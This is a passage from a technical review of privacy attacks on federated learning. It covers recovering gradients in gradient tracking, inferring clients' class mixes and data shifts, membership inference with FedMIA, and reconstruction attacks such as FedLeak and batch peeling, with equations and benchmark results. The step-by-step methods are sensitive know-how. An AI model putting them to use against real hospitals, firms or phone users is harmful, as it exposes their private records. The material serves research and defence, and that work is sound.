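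The guarantee also requires that the server keep to the groups and that clients not help it. In a group of two, a client that passes its delta to the server also reveals its partner's. A group's sum may still reveal records, just as a delta from one client with a larger dataset can. Clients can reduce what the sums reveal by adding noise before aggregation, as in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026), although the privacy loss accumulates over rounds.

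Grouping clients helps less if they don't all train the whole model. Some systems give weaker devices only part of it, so the sum for a given parameter may include very few clients. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) presents two attacks by a malicious server on such systems. Even with secure aggregation, the attacks reconstructed records almost perfectly from batches of up to 20.

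### What fellow clients can do with the sums

Another client that holds two successive global models has much the same information as a server under secure aggregation, and it can also subtract its own contribution.

A client trying to separate the other clients' updates over many rounds would need to see every global model and know who took part in each round, which is more plausible in a small research network than among phones. Kerkouche and colleagues point out that such a client could run PROLIN as well as the server could. It could also watch for changes in the other clients' data without separating their updates.

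The single-round attack by Wilson and colleagues avoids the problem by not separating the clients. A server could do the same under secure aggregation without a device log or a fixed model, but the attacker doesn't learn whose data the reconstructed images came from.

Unlike the server, a fellow client knows some of the images that went into the combined update, because they are its own. Those images should appear among the reconstructions, so a client that doesn't know the learning rate or the total number of images can try different values and keep those that best recover its own images. Wilson and colleagues found that reconstruction quality drops quickly as the guessed learning rate moves away from the true one, but within a factor of ten the drop is smooth enough for an attacker to refine the guess.

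Uneven dataset sizes didn't protect the clients, as results were almost the same when half had 21 images and half had 11 as when all had 16. The number of clients mattered more, and with 16 clients only some of the images were still recognisable. Extra local steps also made the reconstructions worse, but only because the attacker treated all the clients as one. When Wilson and colleagues told the attacker which labels belonged to which client, which a real attacker wouldn't know, and let it simulate each client separately, more local steps no longer reduced the quality.

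### Gradient tracking without a server

Some systems have no server, and clients exchange messages directly with their neighbours in a network. In gradient tracking, a common method for such systems, each client keeps its own copy of the model, $x$, and a second list of numbers, $y$, which tracks the average gradient across the network. Clients can reduce communication by exchanging messages only at every second step and training locally in between. These local steps might seem to hide some of the gradients.

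Maithripala, Qiu and Lin (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates*, prove that they hide none of them. Write $x^k$, $y^k$ and $g^k$ for all the clients' models, trackers and gradients at step $k$. The models start at zero, and each tracker starts as the client's own gradient, so $y^0 = g^0$. At a silent step, which has an even number,

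$$x^{k+1} = x^k - \eta y^k, \qquad y^{k+1} = y^k + g^{k+1} - g^k$$

At a communicating step, which has an odd number, each client also mixes in its neighbours' values, using a table of weights $W$:

$$x^{k+1} = W x^k - \eta y^k, \qquad y^{k+1} = W y^k + g^{k+1} - g^k$$

The attacker knows $W$ and $\eta$ and sees $x^k$ and $y^k$ only at the odd steps. The attacker can recover the client's first two gradients from the first message. Since $x^1 = -\eta g^0$, dividing by $-\eta$ gives $g^0$, and since $y^0 = g^0$, the tracker $y^1$ equals $g^1$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and a client with a one-parameter model sends $x^1 = -0.5$ and $y^1 = 4$, its first two gradients were 5 and 4.

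From then on, the attacker repeats the same calculation for each new message. Suppose it knows $x^k$, $y^k$ and $g^k$ at some odd step:

1. It calculates the hidden model $x^{k+1} = W x^k - \eta y^k$.
2. The next message contains $x^{k+2}$, and the change in the model reveals the hidden tracker: $y^{k+1} = (x^{k+1} - x^{k+2})/\eta$.
3. The change in the tracker reveals the hidden gradient: $g^{k+1} = y^{k+1} - W y^k + g^k$.
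4. The message also contains $y^{k+2}$, which gives the next gradient: $g^{k+2} = y^{k+2} - y^{k+1} + g^{k+1}$.

The attacker now has what it needs for the next message, and can continue until it has every gradient from every client. These gradients are exact, and the attacker knows the model at which each was computed, which is the easiest case for gradient inversion.

The proof works because each pair of steps produces two new gradients and each message contains two lists of numbers. A FedAvg client that takes two local steps sends only one list, the sum of its two gradients, and the server can't split it this way. With two silent steps between messages, a gradient-tracking client would compute three gradients for every two lists it sent, and the calculation would no longer determine them all. But earlier research had found that silent steps beyond the first save no further communication,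 so people have the most reason to use the vulnerable version. As a remedy, Maithripala and colleagues add noise to both lists before each exchange.

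## Tracking how a client's data change over time

An observer could learn from a hospital's deltas that the share of its scans with pneumonia has doubled since last month, even if nobody can reconstruct a single scan. The observer only needs to compare rough summaries of the deltas from one round to the next.

The server also needs to see the same client often. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) distinguishes federations of businesses from federations of consumers. The server can select the same few businesses repeatedly, but when the participants are thousands or millions of phones, each has little chance of repeated selection. A server could therefore follow a hospital or a factory across rounds, but it would get only a few scattered deltas from most phones.

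### The class mix in the last layer

Recovering labels is usually a step towards reconstructing images, but the mix of labels can itself be sensitive. In a hospital's data it shows how common each diagnosis is, and in a shop's data it shows what sells.

The last layer of a classifier adds a bias $b_c$ to the score of each class $c$, so the bias has the same gradient as the score. As in label recovery with cross-entropy loss, that is $p_c - 1$ for a record of class $c$ and $p_c$ for any other. The average over a batch is

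$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = \bar p_c - q_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of records that belong to it. If the client takes one step with learning rate $\eta$, its bias changes by $\Delta b_c = \eta(q_c - \bar p_c)$, and therefore

$$q_c = \bar p_c + \frac{\Delta b_c}{\eta}$$

The server can compute the second term. It doesn't know $\bar p_c$, which depends on the client's records.

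Suppose a three-class model gives each record, on average, a probability of 0.6 for the correct class and 0.2 for each of the others. Half of a client's records belong to class A in round 1, but by round 2 classes A and C have swapped shares. The global model barely changes between the two rounds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records, round 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average probability, round 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
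| Bias gradient, round 1 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Share of records, round 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average probability, round 2 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Bias gradient, round 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The gradients for A and C change sign, so the server can tell that A has become rarer and C more common. To measure the shift, it has to guess the average probabilities. If it assumes one third for every class, it estimates shares of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25 in round 1 and the same shares in reverse order in round 2. The direction is right, but the estimated shift is 18 percentage points instead of the actual 30.

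A server with a few records of its own from each class can do better. By running them through the model, it finds the pattern of 0.6 and 0.2, which means that $\bar p_c = 0.2 + 0.4\,q_c$. The formula becomes

$$q_c = \frac{0.2 + \Delta b_c / \eta}{0.6}$$

and gives the exact shares in both rounds.

The signal fades as the model improves, because an accurate model's predictions already follow the client's mix of classes. If the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, the same shift would change the bias gradients for A and C by 0.009 instead of 0.18. To recover the shift, the server would divide by 0.03 instead of 0.6, which magnifies any error in its estimate of the predictions.

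### Estimating the mix from real updates

*Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning* (Ramakrishna and Dán, 2022) shows that the server can get the exact mix of class labels in the first round if it sets the last layer's weights to zero in the initial model. The model then gives every record the same probabilities, which the server can compute from the biases alone. This works only if the client takes a single step on all its data, as FedSGD clients do.

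After the first round the weights are no longer zero, and a FedAvg client's predictions also change during its local steps. Ramakrishna and Dán therefore propose four estimators. The simplest still treats the weights as zero and needs no auxiliary data (data the observer has from elsewhere). The other three need auxiliary records from every class that resemble the clients' own. For these, the server trains copies of the global model on one class at a time and notes the predictions, the changes in the biases or the changes in the last layer's weights, depending on the estimator. It then solves for the mix of classes that best explains the client's update.

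The test of the estimators used ten clients, each with 100 to 3,000 records and a random mix of classes. The clients made five passes over their data in each round. The table gives the squared error, summed over the ten classes, for CIFAR-10 photographs and for handwritten digits.

| What the server uses | Photographs, round 1 | Photographs, round 20 | Digits, round 1 | Digits, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
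| Biases, treating the weights as zero | 0.121 | 0.066 | 0.158 | 0.204 |
| Predictions on auxiliary data | 0.703 | 0.019 | 0.868 | 0.446 |
| Bias changes on auxiliary data | 0.249 | 0.017 | 0.138 | 0.169 |
| Weight changes on auxiliary data | 0.884 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.135 |

For random mixes of this kind, guessing equal shares for all ten classes would give an average error of about 0.08. By round 20, all four estimators do better than that on the photographs, and the best is typically off by about 0.04 per class. On the digits, none of the four beats the equal-shares guess, and three are less accurate than they were in round 1. Waiting therefore helps an attacker on the photographs but not on the digits. Ramakrishna and Dán conclude more broadly that it helps, because local training changes the model less in later rounds. It may fail on the digits because networks learn them quickly and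 the signal in the bias fades.

The clients kept the same mix throughout, so the results don't show how small a shift the server could detect. For clients that use all their data in every round, Ramakrishna and Dán suggest averaging the simplest estimator's results over many rounds. This would make the estimate steadier but also blur any change in the mix.

A client can hide its original class proportions by duplicating records from its rarer classes until all classes are equally common. When clients did this in a two-class test on census data, every estimator returned 50%, whatever the original proportions. These estimates were correct for the balanced data the clients had trained on.

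A server may estimate the mix to speed up training rather than to spy, because lopsided data slow training down. In another census test, the global model improved faster when the server left out the clients that it estimated to have the most uneven mixes.

### Finding a client's most common class

An attacker may only want to know a client's most common class, such as a shop's bestselling type of product. *PPA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a preference profiling attack that identifies this class by measuring how much the client's model changes when trained further on each class. The more records of a class the model has already trained on, the less it changes when trained on a few more.

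1. The server takes the client's returned model and makes one copy per class. It trains each copy on a few auxiliary records of that class and adds up the absolute changes in all the parameters, divided by the learning rate. The total is the model's sensitivity to the class.
2. It compares these sensitivities with those of the aggregated model that it sent the client in the previous round.
3. A classifier turns the differences into a prediction of the client's most common class. The server has trained this classifier beforehand, on models that it built from auxiliary data with a known class mix.
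4. The server accepts the prediction once it has come out the same in several consecutive rounds.

Averaging in all the other clients' models makes the differences small. The server therefore sends the target a global model that averages the target's model with only a few others, from clients that seem to have very little data from the target's most common class. The target's local training then lowers the sensitivity to that class more. With 12 clients, adding one to four other models worked best.

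This server picks the models in the average to suit the attack and sends different clients different global models, so it is not honest-but-curious. Clients could notice the differences if they compared their copies. Zhou and colleagues reply that clients normally communicate only with the server, and that some personalised systems send clients different models anyway.

With 150 auxiliary records per class, the attack identified the most common class 89% of the time for digits and 97% of the time for CIFAR-10 photographs. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time on either dataset. The attack identified shops' bestselling category 78% of the time and the most common facial expression in people's photos 88% of the time. The facial expression task was easy because one expression made up more than two thirds of the photos. Accuracy falls when the two most common classes are close in size.

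In further tests on facial expressions, accuracy was 86% with 150 auxiliary records per class, 82% with 100 and 68% with 20. Guessing would give 14%. The number of clients mattered less, with 89% accuracy among ten clients and 83% among 100, because the server needs only a few suitable models for its average. Longer training by the clients made little difference, with 88% accuracy after one local pass and 87% after 20.

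The attack on a client ends once the server has accepted a prediction. The server would have to keep running the attack to detect a change in a shop's bestseller.

### Reading accuracy over many rounds

How far the last layer moves depends not only on the class mix but also on the size of the client's dataset and the length of its local training, which the server may not know. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, therefore look at how well the client's model performs on each class. A client with few records of a class tends to return a model that does badly on new examples of it.

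The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with auxiliary data for every class. It first estimates the size of the client's dataset by training on auxiliary datasets of different sizes until the length of the gradient matches the client's. It then creates hundreds of virtual clients with datasets of about that size. Some of these datasets have nearly equal class shares, some contain only a few classes, and others have random, uneven mixes.

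The virtual clients train each new global model locally but send nothing back, so they don't affect the federation. After every round, the server records their models' accuracy on each class. An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, learns to predict a virtual client's class mix from this record. The server then tests the real client's models on public data in the same way and gives the results to the LSTM, which estimates that client's class mix.

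Ma and colleagues add up the absolute errors in the estimated share of each class. For the most uneven random mixes of facial expressions, their method's error was 0.10, compared with 0.41 for Dai and colleagues' method and 0.55 for Ramakrishna and Dán's. For digits, the errors were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.53, respectively. An error of 0.08 over ten classes averages less than one percentage point per class.

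On nearly equal mixes, Dai and colleagues' method had a lower error than Ma and colleagues' method for digits (0.037 against 0.044) and news articles (0.049 against 0.063), although Ma and colleagues state that their method clearly beats the others on such mixes. Each class share in this test was within 10% of an equal share, so guessing equal shares would give an error of about 0.05. The uneven mixes are a more meaningful test, but the clients under attack came from the same simulation as those the LSTM learned from. A real client whose data differ from the auxiliary data would be harder to profile.

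Although the method uses many rounds, it produces a single estimate for the whole period. A server could train the LSTM on virtual clients whose mixes change over time, but all the virtual clients in these tests had fixed mixes.

### When something enters or leaves the data

Class shares cover only what the model is learning to predict. An observer can also detect when a property unrelated to the task appears in the data, as Melis and colleagues found with photographs of people of the same gender. Networks learn many features that their task doesn't require, especially in the earlier layers, and these features also affect the gradients.

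In these experiments, the attacker is a fellow client. It uses its own auxiliary data to compute gradients from batches with and without a given property, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies the classifier to the other clients' combined update in each round. For a common property, such as whether a photo shows a group, the attacker can use any large public dataset. To find out when a particular person appears, it needs photos of that person, but they don't have to be the same ones the target has.

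In one test, two clients trained a model to recognise gender. The target client's photos showed one person in iterations 0 to 500 and 1,500 to 2,000, and another person in iterations 500 to 1,000 and 2,000 to 2,500. Each person's classifier gave its highest scores during the periods when that person was in the photos. A classifier for a third person, who never appeared, gave very low scores throughout.

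The method also worked on FedAvg updates. Two clients trained together for 250 rounds before a third joined with photos of a particular person. The attacker's scores for that person rose from about 0 to almost 1 right after it joined. The timing also suggests which client the photos came from, information that a combined update normally hides.

Some properties can't be detected this way. With five participants or fewer, the attack detected two people's faces in FedAvg updates but failed on two others, even though the attacker had trained the classifiers in the same way. With single-gradient updates, detection was still fairly good among 12 participants but got worse as more were added. Some reviewers' writing was still recognisable among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

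In *FL-TIA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues apply the idea to organisations that jointly train a model to detect network intrusions. Each organisation's training data include traffic from attacks on its own network, so changes in its model can show when it was under attack and how quickly it recovered.

In the first of two methods, a malicious client tries to find out when a given record entered the training data. The client needs about 1,000 genuine records to train a generative network that produces similar ones. It adds some of the generated records to its own training data, then trains a detector to identify which records the federation has trained on from the global model's outputs. Because the detector becomes less accurate as the data change, the client updates it every round. If a record's estimated probability of being in the training data crosses a threshold between two rounds,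 the record probably entered between them.

The success rate was about 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the test used generated records that the attacker had inserted, so it doesn't show how well the method would date another organisation's records.

The second method is passive and estimates the share of attack traffic in one organisation's data. The observer must see that organisation's own models, so it is most likely the server, although Sandeepa and colleagues describe an eavesdropper. The observer trains reference models on generated data with 1%, 50% and 99% attack traffic, then runs the same generated records through these and the organisation's model. The more similar the organisation's model's outputs are to those of a reference model, the closer their shares of attack traffic are likely to be. The observer converts these similarities into percentages using curves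 fitted to 15 further models with known shares.

The typical error was about 8 percentage points when the organisation's model had trained on 1,000 records, 14 points with 5,000 and 17 points with 10,000. That is precise enough to detect a rise in the share of hostile traffic from 20% to 80%, but not to follow small daily changes. Devices that train on short periods of data are the most exposed.

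### Watching a competitor's production

*Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) considers manufacturers that train a shared model to predict defects. When one manufacturer starts making a new component, its defect rate may change temporarily. A competitor in the same federation could use that change to time its own product launch.

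The competitor is an honest-but-curious client, and the only auxiliary data it needs are its own, because companies that train such a model together have similar data. In each round, it can compare three things with the round before:

- the weights of the global model
- the activations, meaning the outputs of the model's layers when the competitor runs its own data through it
- the gradients, which it approximates by the global delta

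The competitor first removes its own contribution from the global model. With two clients, this leaves exactly the other client's model. The global model that arrives at the start of a round reflects the other clients' training in the previous round, so the competitor always learns of a shift in their data one round late.

Brunner and Montuoro use three metrics to compare lists of numbers $A$ and $B$ from successive rounds. One is the cosine similarity. Another is what they call the Procrustes distance, which as they define it is just the ordinary distance $\lVert A - B \rVert$. The third is the central moment discrepancy,

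$$\text{CMD}(A, B) = \lVert \mathrm{E}(A) - \mathrm{E}(B) \rVert + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \lVert C_k(A) - C_k(B) \rVert$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ is the average and $C_k$ is the average of the $k$th powers of the deviations from it. It measures whether the two sets of numbers have the same average, spread and overall shape.

The first experiment used a single model trained on handwritten digits. Changing the mix of even and odd digits from about 50:50 to 80:20 had no visible effect on the model's validation loss, but it did affect the activations and gradients. It affected the weights less. For weights and activations, the later layers were more informative than the earlier ones, which makes sense for a change in class proportions.

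In the federated tests, two clients trained together and one changed its mix of training data. Brunner and Montuoro extended the recent trends of each metric and of the validation loss in straight lines, then measured how far each actual value was from its line in the round when the mix changed.

| Dataset | What worked | How the validation loss reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gradients, by central moment discrepancy | Only to severe shifts |
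| Pictures of clothing | Gradients, by cosine similarity | Only to severe shifts |
| Census records | Activations, by central moment discrepancy | Slightly, even to small shifts |

For the digits and clothing, the size of the jump was a poor indicator of the size of the shift, and small shifts sometimes produced larger jumps than severe ones. For the census records, the jump grew in proportion to the shift.

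The shifts were still visible with up to ten clients, even though three of the ten changed their mix at the same time. With more than two clients, the competitor can't tell which one changed, but in a small industry it may be able to guess.

A real competitor would have a harder task because it wouldn't know in advance which metric suits the data or which round to examine. The census model's activations also changed gradually over a number of early rounds, before any shift, while the model was still settling. The shift caused a sudden spike, but a company that introduced a new product slowly might not cause one.

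### Whether a client used a given record

An observer who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, can use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular hospital trained on it. PROLIN attempts this using only sums of updates. A server that sees each client's updates separately can use the attack in *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues), which compares the target client with all the others in every round.

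The natural test for membership is a likelihood ratio. If $I$ is the target client's update, the server would like to compute

$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(I)}{p_{\text{out}}(I)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ describe how likely such an update is if the client trained with the record and without it. The server can't estimate $p_{\text{in}}$, because it has no updates that it knows to include the record. It can estimate $p_{\text{out}}$ from the other clients. FedMIA assumes that no two clients have the same record, so at most one of the others can have trained on it.

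What remains is a one-sided test of whether the target's update would be unusual for a client without the record. In each round, the server carries it out as follows:

1. It computes the record's gradient at the global model and measures its cosine similarity to every client's update, with the sign of the delta reversed. A client that trained on the record should have a higher similarity.
2. It discards any other client whose similarity is more than three standard deviations above the average, since that client may have the record. It then fits a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the rest.
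3. It calculates what share of the curve lies below the target's similarity $M_t$.

The final score averages this share over all $T$ rounds:

$$\tilde\Lambda = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the score exceeds a threshold, the server concludes that the client used the record.

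Suppose the other clients' similarities average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target's is 0.035. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the target's score for the round is 0.93. One such score is weak evidence, because about 7% of clients without the record would score as high by chance. But over hundreds of rounds, clients without the record should average about 0.5, while a client with it should average higher. Averaging can't correct for a client whose other data happen to resemble the record, since its score would be high in every round.

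The filter in step 2 does nothing in the main experiments, which had ten clients, because none of nine values can be more than about 2.8 standard deviations from their average. This probably matters little, because another client with the record would raise the average and correctly make the target look less suspicious.

The table shows what many rounds and the other clients each contribute. It gives the share of a client's CIFAR-100 photographs that each attack identified while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the photographs the client had not used. FedMIA can use the model's loss on the record instead of the similarity. AlexNet and ResNet-18 are image networks.

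| Network and measure | One round | Many rounds | FedMIA: many rounds and other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, similarity | 7.3% | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet, loss | 0.2% | 25.3% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-18, similarity | 5.5% | 44.0% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-18, loss | 0.4% | 16.8% | 57.4% |

When the attack uses similarity, most of the gain over a single round comes from using many rounds, and comparing the client with others adds another 12 to 25 percentage points. When it uses loss, the comparison adds more than the extra rounds do. On photographs of skin diseases, FedMIA's advantage depended on the network. With AlexNet, its better version identified 62.3% and the best older attack 41.0%, but with ResNet-18 the figures were 35.6% and 32.2%. When clients trained an image generator instead of a classifier, FedMIA identified no more than 4.5%.

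FedMIA needs no auxiliary dataset, but the server must have the record itself and each client's separate update, so secure aggregation blocks it. Clients were more vulnerable when they did more local training and when there were more of them, since the server then has more updates to compare. The attack's results improved over most of the 300 rounds and then declined slightly, perhaps because late updates carry less information about individual records. Because the score is an average over the whole run, it indicates whether a client used the record but not when.

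Clients with very uneven class mixes were the most exposed. In the most uneven setting, FedMIA identified 98% to 99% of their photographs, but following the loss over many rounds also identified about 95%. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a client has only one class, a record's label is strong evidence of whether the client used it. A server that has worked out which class that is can rule out every record from the other classes without further testing.

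## How well reconstruction works under realistic conditions

Researchers disagree about whether reconstruction threatens deployed systems. Many experiments have used small networks, small batches or barely trained models, and some gave the attacker information that a real server wouldn't have. Sceptics conclude that ordinary federated training already hides most of the data. Others reply that the early attacks used poor search methods, and that better attacks succeed under ordinary settings.

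### The sceptical case

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the conditions under which nine earlier attacks succeeded. Seven dealt only with clients that take one local step, and eight targeted only the start of training. Three required general knowledge of what the clients' data look like. One required batch normalisation statistics, the averages and spreads that many image networks use to rescale their layers' outputs. An attacker can use these statistics to steer the search towards images that reproduce them, but clients don't need to send them. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that the strongest attacks relied on these statistics and on known labels.

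Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack, mostly on the image network ResNet-18. They consider optimisation attacks, which search for images with a matching gradient, the most practical because these attacks need only what the server already has. But the attacks are weak, even when the server can replay the client's training with the right settings. Under that condition, the cosine search by Geiping and colleagues reached only 11.5 to 15.2 dB when clients made one to five passes over CIFAR-100 photographs.

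Generative attacks use an image generator to keep their reconstructions plausible. One produced convincing pictures of the right class even after Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, so the pictures came almost entirely from the generator and the label. A second attack worked only on networks with the sigmoid activation function, which few current networks use, and a third needed a dataset similar to the client's.

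Analytic attacks solve for the records directly. "Robbing the Fed", which sorts images into bins, recovered exact copies of at least 60 images from batches of 64, but it adds a layer to the model that clients can easily detect.

This comparison is better evidence of the limits of one search method from 2020 than of search methods in general. PI-SME still reached 23.2 dB after 250 local steps, although on a much smaller network.

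### A better search

In Fan and colleagues' tests on single images, an older search produced noisy reconstructions because it failed to find any image whose gradient matched the real one. The usual explanation had been that many different images produce the same gradient. The search stopped when its images' gradients were at a distance of about 0.15 to 0.2 from the real one. When Fan and colleagues added noise of 16/255 to each pixel of the real images, the gradients were closer than that, at a distance below 0.1.

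For large networks, comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns supports this view. The ResNet10 network that Fan and colleagues used for handwritten digits has 4.9 million parameters, 48 times the number of pixels in a batch of 128 digits. However, this argument applies only to a single exact gradient. Fake images may still fit a delta from many local steps better than the real ones do.

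Their attack, FedLeak, makes two main changes to the search. It compares only the half of the gradient entries that are largest for the fake images. It also adjusts the pixels using a blend of two slopes,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\nabla D(\hat X) + \lambda\,\nabla D(\hat X + \phi)$$

where $D$ is the mismatch, $\phi$ is a small step in the direction in which $D$ rises fastest, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The blend approximates a penalty on the steepness of $D$, which steers the search away from places where a small step has unpredictable effects.

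Fan and colleagues reviewed published studies and industrial software to choose realistic settings. They settled on 100 clients, batches of 16 to 64, and a network pretrained on other photographs. They attacked at the start of training and then every 2,000 rounds up to round 10,000. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, FedLeak reached 23.1 dB, while three older attacks reached at most 11.3 dB.

The hardest images were microscope pictures of lung and colon tissue. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for batches of 16. ROGS is an older attack that also had access to the general distribution of the clients' data.

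| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLeak | 18.4 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| ROGS | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 10.4 |

Twelve steps amount to one pass over a client's 200 images. With 12 steps, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions showed largely the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35% for ROGS. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, because tissue images of one type look alike and Fan and colleagues compared each original with the most similar reconstruction. Even so, a hospital could hardly accept this risk. Taking 12 steps instead of one also lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

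### Starting weights and training progress

An attack's success also depends on how the server sets the model's weights before training. Zhu, Yang and colleagues, in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, attribute this to sparsity, the share of a gradient's entries that are zero. On face photographs, the cosine search reached 18.9 dB with one common random scheme, where 20% of entries were zero, and 11.2 dB with weights transferred from a pretrained model, where 34% were zero.

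Their attack has two stages. The first matches the direction of the gradient, with extra weight on the non-zero entries. The second keeps the direction and also matches the size of each entry:

$$1 - \cos(\tilde g, g) + \lambda \sum_j \frac{|\tilde g_j - g_j|}{1 + |g_j|}$$

With one image, one local step and an unfavourable random scheme, the attack reached 47.7 dB on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.5 dB for the best competing attack. On faces at 224 by 224 pixels, it reached 20.6 dB, compared with 14.8 dB.

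The evidence that sparsity is the cause is weaker than the results. When Zhu and colleagues added the components one at a time, the stage designed for sparse gradients barely changed the PSNR on faces, from 14.8 dB to 14.7 dB. The second stage produced nearly all the improvement. Its denominator probably matters little, since most gradient entries are far smaller than 1.

FedLeak scored only 11 to 14 dB in these tests, although a single image and a single step should be easier than the conditions Fan and colleagues set. Zhu and colleagues ran all the attacks in a shared framework that differs from FedLeak's setup, so the gap may partly reflect how well each attack was tuned, and the ranking of these attacks evidently depends a good deal on who runs them.

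Starting from a pretrained model gives only limited protection. For batches of 32 tissue images, FedLeak reached 19.6 dB in the first round with random weights and 17.7 dB with pretrained ones. Fan and colleagues saw little further change after several rounds. Guo and colleagues found that the older cosine search did clearly worse on trained models, whose gradients differ less from one image to another. But training improved the results of a malicious attack that makes one image dominate the gradient.

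### Batch size and local steps

Larger batches weaken every search. FedLeak's PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 23.1 dB with batches of 16 images to 19.8 dB with batches of 64. The attack by Zhu and colleagues clearly outperformed the other attacks on batches of up to eight images, but only matched the best of them on batches of 16 or more.

The method lost its advantage when clients took more than one local step, even with small batches. On batches of one to eight faces, one local step gave it an average PSNR about 5 dB higher than that of the strongest competing method, but with more steps the two were practically the same. For a single face, one extra step cut the method's PSNR from 21.6 to about 15 dB. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for clients that compute very little per round, such as phones with few records.

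Summing several clients' deltas before the server sees them can protect against reconstruction. With 12 local steps on batches of 16, FedLeak became much weaker when the server saw only the sum of two clients' updates, and it failed with three, whose sum covers 576 images. But secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum to the server, added about 700 seconds of computation per client per round in this test, compared with 2.6 seconds for training. Fan and colleagues found that most studies avoid such methods because of this overhead.

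The evidence conflicts on whether repeated labels make reconstruction harder. In a test by Guo and colleagues with four CIFAR-10 images, reconstruction quality fell from 22.0 dB when all the labels differed to 14.0 dB when all were the same. FedLeak did slightly better on clients with one class of tissue (18.8 dB) than on clients with five (17.7 dB). Its comparison is less extreme than Guo's, because a batch of 32 images from five classes always contains many repeated labels. With only one class, the attacker is also less likely to get the labels wrong.

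### Resolution and architecture

Guo and colleagues derive an error bound that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. Doubling the images' height and width therefore doubles the bound, while doubling the batch size raises it by 41%. Like the theorem behind TGIAs-RO, the proof assumes that the mismatch has a single lowest point, which is doubtful. In their experiments, larger images were indeed harder to reconstruct.

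An image's content may affect reconstruction quality more than its size. In batches of 64, FedLeak reached 22.2 dB on skin lesions at 224 by 224 pixels but 19.8 dB on CIFAR-10 photographs at 32 by 32. Skin lesion images mostly show a dark patch on a smooth background, which makes them easier to reconstruct but also allows a blurred guess to score well.

Guo and colleagues advise using complicated networks, because the cosine search did worse on ResNet-50 with one image than on ResNet-18 with 64. Fan and colleagues found the opposite over a smaller range of network sizes. Increasing the depth from 10 layers to 34 raised FedLeak's PSNR on tissue images from 17.7 to 18.9 dB, and widening the 10-layer network raised it to 19.4 dB. A larger network gives the attacker more equations but also makes the search harder, so the effect may depend on the attack. Guo and colleagues' advice is therefore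 risky for an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect. Among the networks Fan and colleagues tried, FedLeak's PSNR was lowest on a vision transformer, at 15.6 dB.

### Peeling a batch apart

An exact attack by a server that doesn't tamper with the model would avoid both the poor quality of the searches and the risk of detection. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents one for a particular type of network. It first uses the division that recovers a record when no other record in the batch activates the same neuron. Earlier attacks of this kind stopped there, but this one then subtracts each recovered record's contribution from the whole gradient, which may leave another record as the only one activating some neuron.

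Take the two records from the first example, $(2, 5, 1)$ with an error of 2 and $(6, 0, 4)$ with an error of 6. Suppose that only the first activates neuron A, that both activate neuron B, and that each record has the same error at every neuron it activates. Without the averaging, the gradients are:

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (4, 10, 2) | 2 | (2, 5, 1) |
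| Neuron B | (40, 10, 26) | 8 | (5, 1.25, 3.25) |
| Neuron B after subtraction | (36, 0, 24) | 6 | (6, 0, 4) |

The idea comes from Luby transform codes, which protect data against losses in transmission. The sender transmits combinations of randomly chosen pieces of a message, and the receiver uses any piece that arrives alone to help decode the combinations containing it.

To subtract a record, the attacker needs its label. If only record $x$ activates neuron $j$, the neuron's bias gradient is

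$$h_j = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_k p_k J_{kj} - J_{yj}\Big)$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, $J_{kj}$ is how strongly neuron $j$ affects that class's score, and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker can compute everything except $y$, so it tries every label and keeps the one that fits. If the ratio is really a mixture of records, no label fits, and the attacker discards it.

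The table shows the share of records that a passive observer recovered from one FedSGD gradient of a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Phone motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
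| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

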